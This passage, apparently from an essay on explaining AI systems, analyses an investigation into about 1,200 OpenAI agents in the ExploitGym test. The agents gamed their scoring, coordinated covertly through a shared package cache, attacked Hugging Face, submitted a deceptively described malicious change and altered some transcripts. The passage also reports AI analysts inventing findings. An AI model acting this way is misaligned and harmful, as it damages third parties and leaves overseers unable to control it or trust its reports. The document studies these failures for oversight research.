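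Sterz and colleagues find the list in Article 14 uneven. A stop button is a specific requirement, but "properly understand" is open to many interpretations. The list names over-reliance but omits other psychological problems, such as exhaustion. It also requires overseers to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. In the burst-pipe claim, an overseer could correctly interpret the $3,900 as the recorded amount minus the deductible and still approve it because they hadn't seen the invoice.

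## A test case: the investigation of 1,200 OpenAI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI had to explain the behaviour of agents that were connected in ways nobody had designed. This differs from an insurer's claims system, which the insurer can diagram because people designed its connections.

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a program through a specific flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. By 13 July, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they worked together on other ways to get a passing score. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95%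 of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

### Six days, three people and $400,000 of AI analysis

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth.

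The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and the rest included about 63,000 messages. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which are traces that include each agent's written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 working years.

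The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of sub-agents. This used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators often had to rely on their conclusions without fully checking them. METR took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

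A more serious limit was that OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident, so nobody could rerun one of its agents with a message removed or a mistaken belief corrected. The investigators' causal claims therefore rest on reading the records, without the replays that Canale and Soulis used to test their diagnoses.

### Why single agents joined the attack

At the component level, the investigators asked why an agent with a software puzzle to solve would attack another company. AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and tagged every reason they found in the agents' written reasoning.

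| Reason | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts judged that the scorer was the main reason for about 60% of these agents, and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. This split is less certain than the table, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both reasons and choosing the main one took a lot of judgement. The investigators also didn't have time to inspect the labels closely.

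Agents were interested in the scorer because of a false belief. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a model to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had. An explanation that left out this belief would make the attack look much stranger than it was. Including the belief also lets us predict that agents that knew how the scoring worked should have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face.

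Agents often acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Evidence for this pattern comes from samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried to do so.

An agent's written reasoning can misrepresent why it acted, and even an honest agent can be wrong about the group. The agent that started the main board later saw many others posting there and concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time, not realizing that it had helped inspire them.

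### Assignments, delegation and vetoes

Much of the work on the board came from requests between agents. One agent with a large budget, called PHASEONE[big] in the report, sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

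Direction by a single agent does not explain the attack well. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments related to the attack but was not one of its main coordinators, and only 25 of the 100 agents in the table gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. An agent that received an assignment might also have done the same thing without it.

The agents also developed norms for shared work. "HOLD" told others to leave something alone, "VETO" blocked a proposal, and an "owner" looked after a shared item. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The norms didn't always work. A third agent announced a riskier step, allowed about forty seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

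Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. This came close to an experiment on the coordinators, because by then all eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but many ordinary agents had stopped too, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer, so nobody can tell what would have happened if only the coordinators had stopped.

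### The group's changing projects

A whole-system account can leave out individual agents and describe what the board was mostly about.

| Period | Main activity on the board |
|---|---|
| First hours, from the evening of 8 July | Questions, and joint work on valid solutions |
| Evening of 9 July to early 11 July | General ways to make unsolved tasks look solved |
| Afternoon of 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face, with about 60% of messages and files |
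| 12 and 13 July | Much less activity, after many agents had stopped |

This level is good for predicting what agents will do. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Someone who knew only that could have guessed what an agent on the board would do on 11 July without reading its task or reasoning. The guess would not apply to the tens of thousands of agents in the same experiments that never used the board.

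Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some experiments needed more than one agent, because an agent's run normally ended when it submitted its answer and only other agents could learn from what happened next. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to provide that information. But the investigators never saw the group find a general way to pass the test, and they say it is hard to know how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents. Unlike Anthropic in its search for security flaws, they had no comparison group of agents working alone.

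### Following messages between levels

Message tracing connected the three kinds of account. AI analysts took messages from the board and searched the transcripts to find which agents had written and read them. For the vetoed email, the board contained a request and a reply. The transcripts also showed why one agent had asked, why the other objected, and that the first then complied. To see how the whole group's projects changed, the investigators had a model sort many messages by subject, using the context in which agents wrote and read them.

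The investigators also used tracing to estimate how much of the record was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and had an analyst look for the action that wrote each one. The analyst found the exact action for 93. For six more it found the agent but not the action, often because the transcript ended early or a restart had erased part of it. It could not match the last one. The investigators concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind nearly all the messages, and that these transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The sample alone was consistent with about 86% to 97%, but a separate estimate of how much restarts had erased gave a similar result.

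This test starts from the main board, so it can't detect what agents passed to one another elsewhere. Searches of the transcripts suggested that a small minority of the communication happened off the main board.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. To check these estimates, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, though the largest was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger where there are few of them. The estimates are good enough to put the group's projects in order, but they may not always show which of two agents had an idea first.

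### A sample chosen by signs of intrusion

The investigators started with less coverage. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the second visit, they traced 100 random messages and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could find the writers of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

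The number of transcripts was a problem, and so was the way OpenAI had chosen them. A sample selected for signs of intrusion can show how an intrusion unfolded, but it can't show how common intrusion was, and it is likely to miss much of what happened beforehand. Similarly, an insurer couldn't work out how often it overpays by reading only its overpaid claims.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The transcripts came from a simple search for agents that had used the main board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The investigators could now reconstruct how the large projects developed and estimate how many agents had joined the attack, and they substantially expanded and revised their report. The new set still left out agents that never found the board, so it can't show how similar agents behaved without it.

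### Mistakes in the explanation

The investigators at first mistook a fact about one agent for a fact about the group. They took "PHASEONE" in the messages to be a phase of one of the group's large projects, so an order from a single agent could look like a stage that the whole group had reached. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, which the agent had taken from its task. By then they could trace almost any message to its writer, which made them more confident that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent.

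The AI analysts made other mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them as real. A few lines of code would probably catch the first kind of mistake by comparing the number of records in a figure with the number in the dataset. Invented findings are harder to catch, because someone has to check them against the transcripts.

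GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second GPT-5.6 Sol analyst to review the case, and its account was even less accurate. It suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but they couldn't rule out deception, particularly because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation.

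Some results depended heavily on definitions. Early estimates put the share of agents that showed interest in tampering with their records at around 50%, using loose criteria that also covered some other ways of interfering with the scorer. The final report uses a narrower definition and gives "at least 20%". Across 1,300 transcripts, that is the difference between about 650 agents and about 260. Both figures may be right under their own definitions, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which definition was used.

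Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors. They also say nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI analysts.

### The package cache

OpenAI gave its agents a package cache so that they could install software without contacting the public internet directly. The agents shared this cache, although their task, attacking a program through a given flaw, didn't require them to. A short description of the test might have read "each agent works alone in its own sandbox and can install packages". That leaves out the shared cache, where the agents could notice one another's activity and which they ended up using to communicate. A better short description would have included a condition, such as "the agents are isolated as long as they share no service that stores what they write".

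People at OpenAI had the information to add that condition. OpenAI's technical report says that agents had been leaving messages for one another in the cache since May, during training. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the cache as an improvised message board, and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

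OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the June alert also reached people who could have acted, and they let the evaluation continue. An earlier alert would have helped only if it had made clear why communication between the agents was dangerous.

### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on the same day. OpenAI's is 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the investigators' is 91. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents.

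Its best evidence concerns the tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Task for task, an unsolved one was far more likely to come up than any of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times

This strongly suggests that unsolved tasks led agents to join the board. But it doesn't quite isolate the cause. Agents may also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that the longer agents could work, the more likely they were to join.

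"Unsolved" and "impossible" also seem to mean different things in the two reports. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, yet models had produced correct answers to all but 198. The scorer didn't check how an agent got its answer, so some accepted answers may have come from unintended routes, which could explain the difference.

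OpenAI also looked at training, which was outside the investigators' remit. It reported that in one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that were off limits, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. In rare cases, agents had also learned to work together through improvised channels. This would help explain why they started using the message board so readily in July, but Wijk and colleagues didn't check OpenAI's claims.

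The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. If OpenAI is right, it should prevent further attacks by keeping solutions out of agents' reach, but if Wijk and colleagues are right, telling agents accurately how the scorer works might work better. The reports also appear to conflict on tampering. The investigators found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, while OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

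Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks because, like the insurer's two assessors, they relied partly on the same source. The investigators got their data from OpenAI, and OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings for its own report.

Unlike the investigators, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym evaluations using the instructions and surrounding software from its ChatGPT product. It found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Instructions and surrounding software can therefore greatly affect what a model does, but OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

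### Conditions for combining the accounts

The investigation met some of the conditions for combining explanations of parts better than others.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Mostly, by the third visit | Names on the board matched agents, but a model could not reliably separate two of the main kinds of project |
| Matching interfaces | Partly | Tracing linked messages to the agents that acted on them, but AI analysts did most of the matching |
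| Every channel covered | Mostly | A small share of messages went elsewhere, and only OpenAI examined the influence of training |
| Known overlap between errors | No | OpenAI's models did most of the analysis, and nobody measured how often their mistakes coincided |
| Valid for the actual inputs | Partly | The final transcripts covered most activity on the board, but some findings come from earlier, narrower samples |

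Together, the accounts suggest that agents looked for shortcuts because their tasks were impossible, found one another through the shared cache, and then exchanged messages that led them to turn separate searches into joint projects. If so, giving each agent its own cache should prevent the joint projects but not the search for shortcuts, while removing the impossible tasks should reduce both. Researchers could test this in a sealed simulation with GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model accounted for only about 5% of the agents and may behave differently from the research model. OpenAI's later evaluations are unlikely to settle the question, because the company removed the cache, restricted network access and expanded its monitoring within a short period.
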